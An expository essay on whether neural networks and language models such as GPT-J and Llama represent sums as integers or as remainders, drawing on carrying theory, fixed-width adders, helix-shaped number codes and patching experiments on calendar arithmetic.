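Besides their tokens, the two tasks differ in size, since there are vastly more 9-digit problems than 3-digit ones. An experiment on 6-digit addition partly controls for this. The usual periods appeared when each token held three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The control is imperfect because the second tokenizer needs far more symbols, so each is trained on fewer examples. Still, splitting the numbers into tokens seems to matter a good deal.

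The network in the AdamW run learned to solve unseen 3-digit problems, but this doesn't show which arithmetic it learned. One could test it on 600 + 700, which it never saw in training. An answer of 300 would suggest a modulus of 1000, and 189 would suggest 1111.

### How remainders and a carry make ordinary addition

The 9-digit networks have a periodic code because their task splits into modular pieces. Single decimal digits are the easiest way to see how such pieces can add up to something that isn't modular.

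Swenberg, in *Carrying and Group Cohomology*, writes each integer as a pair [a, b], which stands for 10a + b, where b is a digit from 0 to 9 and a is any integer. The integer 37 is [3, 7] and 48 is [4, 8]. Adding them gives 10(3 + 4) + (7 + 8). The 15 is not a digit, so we keep its remainder, 5, and move the ten over to the first place. In general,

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c + σ(b, d), b + d modulo 10],

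where the carry σ(b, d) is 1 if b + d is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Here that gives [3 + 4 + 1, 5], or 85. The rule gives the ordinary sum for every pair of integers, although its second place only ever does addition modulo 10.

Without the carry, the same pairs form a different system, in which adding [0, 1] to [0, 0] ten times gives [0, 0] instead of [1, 0]. A remainder alone can't supply the carry, because 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 both leave 5 and only the first carries. A network that adds this way therefore needs some state that depends on whether the digits' sum exceeds 9. In the 9-digit task, the network writes 468 before 314, so it must account for the carry from the middle group before writing that group.

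Dan Isaksen's *A Cohomological Viewpoint on Elementary School Arithmetic* (2002) treats carrying this way for two-digit numbers. If the tens place also keeps only remainders modulo 10, the result is addition modulo 100, and 99 + 1 gives 0. A third digit gives addition modulo 1000, and so on, as nLab's *carrying* describes. Each extra digit makes the number at which sums wrap around ten times larger. Ordinary addition, with no upper limit, requires that another digit always be available.

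The carry can differ from the one taught in school. Swenberg lets the digit 9 stand for 19. Then 8 + 1 is written [−1, 9], since −10 + 19 = 9, and the carry is −1. This is still integer addition, but the integers are written differently. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, count the carry rules that give the usual addition of two-digit numbers after a suitable relabelling. There are 16 in base 4, and their formula gives 100 million in base 10.

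Many of these rules fail on longer numbers. With one of the base-4 rules, addition is associative for two-digit numbers, but with three digits (1 + 2) + 3 gives 322 and 1 + (2 + 3) gives 022. So two ways of adding can agree up to a certain number of digits and differ after that, much as modular and ordinary addition agree until the sum wraps around.

Dawes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 3-digit numbers in bases 3 to 5 and tested them on 6-digit numbers. In base 5, the training numbers went up to 124 and the test numbers up to 15,624. The networks read one pair of digits at a time, starting from the ones, and kept as many values in memory between steps as the base has digits. With the right input format and carry rule, even these simple networks could generalise far beyond their training examples. The format helped because, unlike ordinary text, it supplied the digits in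 the order needed for carrying.

### An 8-bit adder

An 8-bit adder, the part of a simple processor that adds two whole numbers, works in base 2 with eight digits. In that notation 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Adding them column by column from the right gives 00101100 and a carry out of the last column. The adder has no ninth column, so it drops the carry, and the remaining eight digits stand for 44.

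An output of 44 for 200 + 100 is correct as addition modulo 256 but not as ordinary addition, which gives 300. It is also correct if the bit patterns stand for signed numbers from −128 to 127. In two's complement, the usual convention for signed numbers, a pattern that would otherwise stand for 128 or more stands for that number minus 256. The pattern for 200 then means −56, and −56 + 100 is 44.

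Other inputs separate the readings differently. The numbers in the first two columns below are the values of the patterns without a sign.

| Patterns added | Resulting pattern | As ordinary numbers | As signed numbers | Modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 60 | 110 | right | right | right |
| 100 + 100 | 200 | right | wrong: 100 + 100 gives −56 | right |
| 200 + 100 | 44 | wrong: should be 300 | right: −56 + 100 = 44 | right |
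| 156 + 156 | 56 | wrong: should be 312 | wrong: should be −200 | right |

The modular reading is right in every row because dropping the last carry subtracts exactly 256. This makes it a very safe interpretation, but someone using the adder to count money would still call 44 a mistake when the true total is 300. If a second adder receives the dropped carry, the two together give 1 × 256 + 44 = 300. The first adder has not changed, but it is now part of a machine that adds correctly up to 65,535.

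The C programming language has different overflow rules for signed and unsigned types, even on the same hardware. For unsigned types, which hold no negative numbers, arithmetic is modular and "overflow has no meaning", according to the official commentary on the standard, quoted in Seacord's *Clarifying integer terms* (2021). Every C compiler must therefore make the largest unsigned value plus 1 equal 0. For signed types, a sum that is too large has no defined result. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that the program may then do anything, including crash, although many programmers assume that the sum wraps around.

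Seacord also describes checked operations, which compare the result with the ordinary integer sum. If the sum doesn't fit, the operation stores the wrapped value and reports that it isn't the true sum. For example, a checked addition of 200 and 100 into eight bits would store 44 and report the mismatch.

These rules correspond closely to the three candidate arithmetics. Unsigned types follow modular arithmetic, and signed types follow a finite stretch of the integers. For checked operations, the ordinary sum decides what is correct. (A C program that adds two 8-bit values actually computes 300 first, because, as GNU explains, C widens small types before adding. The 44 appears when the program stores the result in eight bits again.)

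According to the commentary that Seacord quotes, signed and unsigned types on two's-complement machines often give the same results except in division, remainders, right shifts and comparisons. The adder processes the bit patterns for 200 and 100 the same way whether the types are signed or unsigned. But a comparison gives 200 as the larger number if they are unsigned and 100 if they are signed, because the signed reading of the pattern for 200 is −56. In C, a written standard determines which reading applies, but a neural network has no such standard, and theories of content disagree about what could take its place.

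### Choosing test inputs

To distinguish modular from ordinary addition, a circuit should be tested on inputs whose sums reach the suspected wraparound point. For a single circle, that point is its period. A code that combines circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats only every 100, so tests on sums below 100 can't show whether it wraps around.

Small networks often have no tokens for numbers larger than the modulus. A network trained on addition modulo 113 can still receive 60 + 65, and a researcher can compare how it processes that sum and 5 + 7. The ordinary sums are 125 and 12, which are equal modulo 113. The final answer cannot show whether the network distinguishes 125 from 12, because it has only 113 possible outputs. The researcher has to examine the internal states and check whether later layers use any difference between them.

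If every sum of two inputs is below the suspected modulus, a longer sum such as 99 + 99 + 99 may exceed it, and some networks accept a third number. Language models also accept numbers several tokens long, but these test the carrying mechanism as well as the circuit that adds single tokens, so a correct answer may be weak evidence about the circuit alone.

Adding a token for 113 to the network trained on addition mod 113 would teach the network an arithmetic instead of showing which one it had. The token's embedding has to be trained on examples, which must include either 113 + 1 = 1 or 113 + 1 = 114. The first builds in the wraparound. The second requires a token for 114 as well, and then one for 115.

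A network may fail on inputs far outside its training data, so a single wrong answer to 600 + 700 would mean little. If the answers to many such sums were all too small by the same amount, that would be good evidence of a wraparound, and the amount would be the modulus. Scattered errors would be consistent with a circuit that works only up to 999. If no available input goes past the suspected modulus, the test can only give a lower bound on the modulus. For example, correct answers to all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would leave ordinary addition and every modulus from 199 upwards possible.

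## Measuring how far the helix code reaches

A language model can receive 150 or 15,000 as easily as 15, so a researcher can test it on numbers past any suspected wraparound. But nobody knows in advance what the model's internal states for numbers look like, so researchers have to estimate their shape from examples. An estimate from small numbers may not hold for larger ones.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes such an estimate for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters each. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, so every input and answer was a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, because its neurons are easier to interpret.

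### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's internal states for 360 consecutive numbers, taken after the first layer, and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The states for 0 to 99 also moved steadily along one direction as the number grew. To capture both patterns, they modelled the state for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

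a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

The first quantity is the straight line, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on one circle. For 37, the line has the value 37 and the four circle positions are (−1, 0), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.31, −0.95) and (−0.68, 0.73). The circle of period 2 has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(πa) is 0 for every whole number. A linear regression then finds the weights that determine how far and in which direction each quantity moves the state.

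Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The wave of period 2 showed up when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, perhaps because it can't complete a whole number of cycles in 361 steps. They call this sensitivity a limitation and rely on later tests for evidence that the period-2 component matters.

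### Patching the fit into the model

To check that GPT-J uses the fitted helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its state for a number from one run into another. Replacing the state for 52 with the state for 37 in a run on 52 + 25, for example, should raise the score for 62. They then patched in the state given by the helix formula instead, and measured how much of the increase remained.

The table compares the helix with three other fits. One used the nine principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, and assumed nothing about numbers. Another used the circles without the line, and the last used the powers of a from a to a⁹. Each fit's score is its largest increase at any layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, as a percentage of the largest increase from patching the whole state. For a modulo 2, patching the whole state had only a small effect, so those percentages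 mean less.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole state and clearly beat the principal components. It still beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answers. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

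On integer division, the helix did worse than the principal components and only as well as the polynomial, which has no periodic part. A quotient such as 37 ÷ 5, which rounds down to 7, depends mostly on how large the number is, so GPT-J's states may encode size in a way that one straight line doesn't capture. More surprisingly, the helix recovered only 68% of the effect on the last task, where the answer is simply a. The helix is therefore good evidence about how GPT-J adds, but an incomplete description of how it represents a number.

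At some layers, a helix in a + b fitted GPT-J's state at the equals sign better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to that position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step where the angles add, so the claim that GPT-J runs a clock is based on the states before and after that step. The sum helix fitted Llama less well, and they think Llama probably adds in a modified way.

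### What the circles leave open

Together, the four circles repeat every 100, so each input from 0 to 99 has its own position on them. This may be why the circles alone did almost as well as the full helix. The sums run from 0 to 198, so every circle position except that of 99 belongs to two possible sums, such as 12 and 112.

A model whose answer depended only on the sum's position on the circles could solve at most 75% of the 10,000 problems. For example, 12 and 112 share a position. Thirteen problems have the sum 12 and 87 have the sum 112, so the best choice at that position is always 112. Making the best choice at every position gives 7,500 correct answers. All three models scored higher than this, although Pythia only just did. Something other than the circles must therefore help determine whether a sum has reached 100.

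The line could supply this with only a rough estimate of the sum. Once the circles have narrowed the sum to 12 or 112, any estimate that is off by less than 50 is enough to pick the right one. But a network that still has access to a could use a comparison instead, because the sum of two numbers below 100 is at least 100 exactly when its last two digits form a number smaller than a. For 60 + 65, the last two digits are 25, which is less than 60. A good score on sums up to 198 therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the line for this.

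### How precise the angles have to be

If the angles were exact, the period-100 circle alone would identify every number from 0 to 99. The other circles help only when the angles contain errors. Neighbouring numbers are 2π/100, or 0.063, radians apart on the period-100 circle and 0.63 radians apart on the period-10 circle. If each angle is off by 0.1 radians, a number could be mistaken for its neighbour on the period-100 circle but not on the period-10 circle.

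| Period | Distance between neighbours, in radians | What an error of 0.1 radians amounts to, in integers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 1.6 |

For 37, the period-100 circle might then give 38.6, which rounds to the wrong number. The period-10 circle might give 6.84, which rounds to 7, the correct last digit. The closest number to 38.6 that ends in 7 is 37, so the two circles together recover the number.

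This works as long as neither angle is off by more than 0.314 radians. An error of that size shifts the number by 0.5 on the period-10 circle and by 5 on the period-100 circle, which is half the distance between consecutive numbers with the same last digit. Using the period-100 circle alone would require an error below 0.031 radians. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the period-100 circle alone would give the correct number about 25% of the time, and both circles together about 99.7% of the time.

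The figure of 0.1 radians is an assumption, but one of the controls gives a rough idea of the real errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to the numbers that don't end in 3, then placed the remaining numbers on it. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95. This placement is too inaccurate to identify a number on its own, but the error is well within what the combination tolerates.

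The line is similarly imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then tried to add numbers by adding their positions on the line. This gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. An R² of 0.997 over this range corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors in the two addends are independent, the total should land within 0.5 of the right answer about 18% of the time, which is close to what they found.

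A coarse line can choose the hundreds digit, the period-100 circle the tens digit, and the period-10 circle the last digit. Extending this code to larger numbers takes either a longer or less noisy line, or more circles. If the line kept the same length and noise while holding the numbers up to 999, its typical error would grow to about 16, and it could still usually tell apart numbers that differ by 100. If it held the numbers up to 9,999, the error would be about 160, which is too large for that. A circle of period 1,000 would add another digit with the same tolerance for noise as the other circles. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an artificial number encoder built this way, with sixteen periods from 0.001 to a trillion and a separate signal for the number's approximate size. Its circles still repeat after a trillion.

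### Errors, carries and noise

If this picture is right, a large enough error in the period-100 angle should leave the last digit correct and change the answer by 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these errors to the layers that read the sum, which also give high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. They had first suspected a missed carry, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common in problems with a carry.

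Whole-number tokens may hide the need to carry, since a rotation past 9 on the period-10 circle can accompany a small rotation on the period-100 circle. But *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found evidence of carries by training probes on all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In three-digit addition, probes could detect whether each column produced a carry with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19, while probes for the separate digits of the sum only reached their highest accuracy after about layer 28. Probes could also identify the sum by layer 19, but each only had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which requires only the last digit. Without interventions, the probes can't show that the model uses the carries.

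Models that read one digit per token have to handle carries more explicitly. They write the answer from left to right, so they must anticipate carries from columns they haven't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. It defines a column's "carry potential" as the total of the next column to its right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The carry into the column is this number rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

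On their account, the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds down, so errors should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. They fitted a noise level of about 0.05, and the resulting curve explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. At that noise level, a potential of 1.51 almost never gives a wrong carry, while 0.9 gives one about 2% of the time and 0.99 about 42%.

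Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Wen and colleagues pushed internal states along the direction from a smaller carry to a larger one, and the output digit changed. States close to a threshold changed with smaller pushes than states far from one. In the second, they calculated each digit from the column total and the carry, taking one from a probe and the other from the true values. They got 96.0% of digits right using the true carry and 90.5% using the true column total, so the probed carry seems to be the weaker part. They acknowledge that they haven't traced the full circuit, and the first experiment covered only one group of column totals.

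The noise level also fits the earlier hypothesis in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that language models use only the next digit to predict a carry. One unit in the next column changes the potential by 0.1, which is twice the noise, but one unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01.

This account doesn't extend to all arithmetic. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) applied the same curve to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, and it predicted the errors worse than a constant rate would. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Noisy angles would be expected to produce this pattern, since the period-2 circle tolerates the largest error, but the Llama and Gemma models in the study did not show it.

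### Other models and longer numbers

Later work suggests that the number code in GPT-J, which dates from 2021, is not a peculiarity of that one early model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of numbers in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model for numbers, but not for other tokens that the models had in common. *Convergent Evolution* reports waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 even in older designs such as LSTMs and classical word embeddings.

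The code can be very exact. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes built from sine waves to read numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text, then tested them on unseen numbers. In most layers of six models, the probes read more than 90% of these numbers exactly. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that circular probes for the separate digits recovered every number in the validation set at the best layer of Mistral 7B. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that the correct digits of a three-digit answer are often readable from a model's internal states.

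The probes could only answer with numbers from 0 to 999, so their exact readings in that range are little evidence about larger numbers. Štefánik and colleagues tested longer numbers in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, which splits numbers into groups of three digits. From the state at the last group, their probe recovered the group just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three groups, and was close to zero for the fifth group back. One state therefore holds roughly nine digits reliably. But the model isn't limited to nine-digit numbers, because later layers can also use the states at earlier groups.

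They also pushed the model's states towards the expected sine-wave pattern when it was about to give a wrong answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The method needs the right answer in advance, so it isn't a practical remedy, but the result suggests that a less exact code causes some of the errors.

### Extending a fit past 99

If the code is exact over some range, that supports matching its states to an initial segment of the natural numbers. In such a match, the model can distinguish the states of different numbers, and sums mostly have their ordinary values. GPT-J's sums match the segment from 0 to 198, with errors in about a fifth of the problems. The segment has no sharp end because noise makes answers less reliable gradually, and a more precise network of the same design could have a longer segment. But with fixed noise and a limited range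 of activity, neighbouring numbers always become indistinguishable beyond some point.

A fit on 0 to 99 can't show where that happens. The periods 2, 5 and 10 repeat 50, 20 and 10 times in that range, so the fit tests them well. The period-100 circle goes around only once, so the data can't test whether 100 returns to the position of 0, as a wraparound would require. The line is also hard to separate from this circle, because over 0 to 99 the sine wave of period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number. Some of what looks like size could therefore be a slow wave, or the reverse.

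The evidence for the repetition is better in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model's states for sums up to 200 and reliably read waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-100 wave completes two cycles over that range. When they patched sums into other prompts, the model sometimes gave an answer 100 too high, which also suggests that it stores the hundred separately.

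Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's input states vary almost linearly along their main direction of variation up to 99, but jump at 100 when numbers up to 360 are included. They concluded that the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. Extending the original line would therefore misplace 137, and using the circles alone would wrongly predict the same state for 137 as for 37.

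The jump also appears in models other than GPT-J. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the hidden states for numbers from 70 to 130 in six models. In all six, the distances were fitted better by assuming that numbers on opposite sides of 100 are further apart than their sizes alone would imply. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this assumption raised the correlation with the measured distances by 0.319 at 100, but by only 0.017 at 150, the control position. That model encodes 99 and 100 as one token each, so a change in the number of tokens can't fully explain the jump.

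GPT-J's sum helix covers answers on both sides of 100 even though its input states jump there, so a jump in the input states doesn't mean that addition stops. The helix's range therefore has to be measured separately for inputs and sums, by fitting it to some numbers and testing it on larger ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their fit on held-out numbers between 0 and 99, which shows that it isn't just overfitted to its examples but leaves numbers above 99 untested.

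## Testing whether later layers treat the sum as an integer or a remainder

The fits to GPT-J show which numbers its states distinguish, but later layers may not use those distinctions. Patching can test whether they do. Researchers can choose two problems whose sums are different integers with the same remainder for the suspected modulus, such as 9 and 21 for a modulus of 12. They can then copy the state for each sum into another run of the model, where the correct output depends on the integer. If the outputs are 9 and 21, the state carries the integer in a form that later layers can use. If both outputs are 9, later layers can use only the remainder.

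The network trained on addition modulo 113 has no suitable second run, because all its outputs are remainders. A language model can do both ordinary addition, such as completing "6 + 8 =" with 14, and modular addition, such as naming the month six months after August, where the sum 14 must be reduced to 2 to give February.

### Days and months on circles

There was good reason to expect remainders for calendar questions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few components from a large stock. They grouped components that point in similar directions and found that in GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay around circles in their usual order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months were also arranged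 this way.

Engels and colleagues then gave two models prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. On weekday questions, Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31. To test whether the models use the circles, they took the state at the word for the starting day or month, moved it to the position of another day or month on the circle, and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole state from a run with the other day or month. They concluded that both models use the circles to add modulo 7 and modulo 12.

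I think this conclusion goes further than the intervention, which shows that the circle carries the starting point of the question.

A model that converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to a month would also change its answer if August were moved to May's place. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, no better than guessing.

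The weekday circle also behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous dial. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early state of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, and the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Clock times in the prompt shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. This doesn't rule out addition modulo 7, which needs only seven positions, but it means the circular shape isn't evidence that the model rotates through the space between them.

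### Where the model adds

Feucht and colleagues looked for the addition itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The questions covered every starting point and offsets of up to two full cycles, so the month sums ran from 2 (one month after January) to 36 (twenty-four months after December). The table gives the model's accuracy by the number of cycles the sum spans.

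| Task | Questions | Overall | Up to one cycle | One to two cycles | Two to three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

On ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, the model scored 97.2%.

The model made mistakes only when the sum went past December. If it rotated around a circle of twelve months, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. Larger offsets don't fully explain the mistakes. Among the 144 questions with offsets of at most twelve months, the percentages imply that the model correctly answered all 66 that stayed within the year and only 52 of the 78 that didn't.

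Accuracy alone is weak evidence about the mechanism, though, because it depends heavily on wording. Llama 3 8B correctly answered nearly all of Engels and colleagues' month questions, including those that went past December. When Feucht and colleagues reworded their question to ask about a pregnant woman's due date, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on offsets of up to a year fell from about 81% to 19%.

To locate the sum, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the internal state that hold one quantity, such as the starting month. Suppose one run has the question "six months after October" and another has "two months after April". If the directions hold the starting month, copying only those from the first run into the second should produce the answer to "two months after October", which is December. They trained the search on 3,584 pairs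 of questions per task and tested it on 512 others. They searched separately for the starting point, the offset and the answer, using at most 16 directions out of the state's 4,096.

In all three calendar tasks, the change from the inputs to the answer happened at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before that layer's neurons acted, copying the directions for the starting point or the offset changed the answer as predicted in 93% to 99% of tests. Just after they acted, copying the directions for the answer worked in 85% of tests for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The answer to an ordinary sum became available at the same place, with 97% success, although the search separated the two addends less well before that point.

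Feucht and colleagues could fit circles of days and months at the word for the starting day or month in every layer. At the last token, where the model combines the starting point with the offset, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum first appeared.

### Copying sums between addition and the calendar

A shared location suggests a shared mechanism. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the answer directions from calendar questions into addition prompts. With the state from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, whatever numbers the addition prompt contained. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or the predicted sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The patch never raised the probability of a month.

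Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers when the model received their states in an addition prompt. For example, six months and eighteen months after March are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21, and the model distinguished them. The search hadn't built in this separation, because the directions for months only had to produce the right month, and 9 and 21 give the same month. If the state at layer 18 held only the remainder modulo 12, the model could not have recovered 21 from it.

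In these experiments, however, the layers that read the state were processing an addition prompt. The results show what the state contains, but a month question might still use only part of it. Feucht and colleagues addressed this by also patching in the opposite direction. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. This patch worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without intervention, and in at least 40% of cases for each of the three calendar tasks. The later layers of a month question can therefore convert an ordinary sum to a month.

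The model's mistakes are evidence against reading the state for 21 as September, the answer it leads to. If a question asks which month is twenty months after October, the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied their states into addition prompts, and the correct sum came out in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had computed the right integer but failed to convert it to the right month, so the conversion is a separate step from the addition.

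In this model, at least, a circular layout of months does not imply addition modulo 12. The circle encodes the month the question starts from, and the model adds using the same number code it uses for ordinary sums.

The results for weekdays are less tidy. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into addition prompts, the outputs were consistently 4 too high, so a sum of 6 came out as 10. The outputs matched the sums only if Monday counted as 5. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They suggest that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering, and say that they don't understand how the model numbers them. They are more confident that all four tasks use the same neurons for addition, because switching off 28 neurons at layer 18 damaged all of them.

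The model also did badly on explicit modular arithmetic questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?" for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse than on the calendar tasks even when the sums covered the same range. Engels and colleagues had found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also failed on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". This suggests that the step from 14 to February isn't a general operation for taking remainders. It may be specific to calendars, perhaps a learned table from numbers to months, but unfamiliar notation could also explain part of the poor performance.

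### The "+100 echo" and the range of the integer reading

When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and sometimes 114 became the more likely of the two. This "+100 echo", as they call it, also occurred with weekdays and hours. Their explanation is that the model never needs the hundreds digit in calendar questions, because the sums reach at most 36 for months and about 70 for hours. In line with this, the directions for calendar sums overlapped much less with the period-100 wave than the directions for ordinary addition did.

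The echo is unsurprising given the periods of the circles that Feucht and colleagues found. On each circle, 14 and 114 share a position, as 37 and 137 do in the helix code, so a state made up only of those positions fits both numbers equally well. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the study by Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in it, describes the addition as a set of small modular sums, one on each circle. In its account, 6 + 8 gives 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10, and the circles together identify 14.

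The separation of 9 and 21 shows that the state is not a remainder modulo 12. If every month sum from 2 to 36 has a distinct state, as the results suggest, that also excludes every other modulus up to 34, since each would give at least two sums the same remainder. A modulus of 35 or more would give every sum a different remainder. The calendar results therefore fit a remainder modulo 100 as well as they fit an integer, and such a remainder would produce the echo in a prompt where 114 is a possible answer.

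For weekdays, the range could be even shorter. Feucht and colleagues found that the model mainly uses periods 2, 5 and 10 there, and point out that these can't distinguish 6 from 16. But the later layers must receive more than the last digit of the sum. The model answered 20 of the 21 weekday questions with sums up to 7 correctly, so it must have handled sums of 3 and 4 correctly. If only the last digit mattered, it would have given the same answers for 13 and 14 as for 3 and 4, and missed all fourteen questions with those sums, because they call for different days. But it missed only six of the 49 questions with sums from 8 to 14.

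Ordinary addition allows a test over a longer range, because the model gets most sums up to 200 right and must keep track of the hundreds digit to do so. This doesn't hold for the calendar task, where the state doesn't seem to determine the hundreds digit. The range over which the state can be interpreted as an integer can therefore differ between tasks that use the same adding mechanism.

The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, released in 2024, and Feucht and colleagues say that the mechanism may not generalise to others. They also didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February, so the step at which the integer becomes a remainder is still unexplained. All their questions count forwards, and questions that count backwards would test the integer reading more stringently. For example, four months before February is October, and 2 − 4 is 10 modulo 12. The subtraction has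 no answer in the natural numbers, so a model that works with them would have to add 12 first or use negative numbers.

### Testing for order

Comparisons are another way to test how later layers use a number. Addition modulo n doesn't preserve any ordering of the remainders, so if later layers rank sums by size, they must be using something besides remainders.

Circle positions alone can't be used to rank numbers by size in general, because numbers such as 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Below 100, no two numbers share all their positions, so a network could in principle learn which of any two is larger. But a weighted sum of the circle coordinates, with fixed weights, can't give a score that always rises with size. For example, the numbers 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97 have the same positions on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle could make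 their scores rise. A weighted sum of that circle's two coordinates is a single wave, which rises for half a turn and falls for the other half. The numbers from 7 to 97 cover nine-tenths of a turn, so the score must fall somewhere between them.

The helix has a straight line as well as circles partly because it is unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone, as Subhash Kantamneni wrote in a blog post about the GPT-J study. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the distance between GPT-J's states for two numbers grows roughly in proportion to their difference for numbers from 0 to 9, and more slowly for numbers from 0 to 99. They took this as further evidence of something beyond periodic features. Neither observation shows that the model uses the line to compare numbers.

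An early direct test of this gave a mostly negative result. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 32. On average, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than the other years. They traced this to a circuit in which attention heads copy the starting year to the end of the sentence and neurons in the last layers raise the scores of later years.

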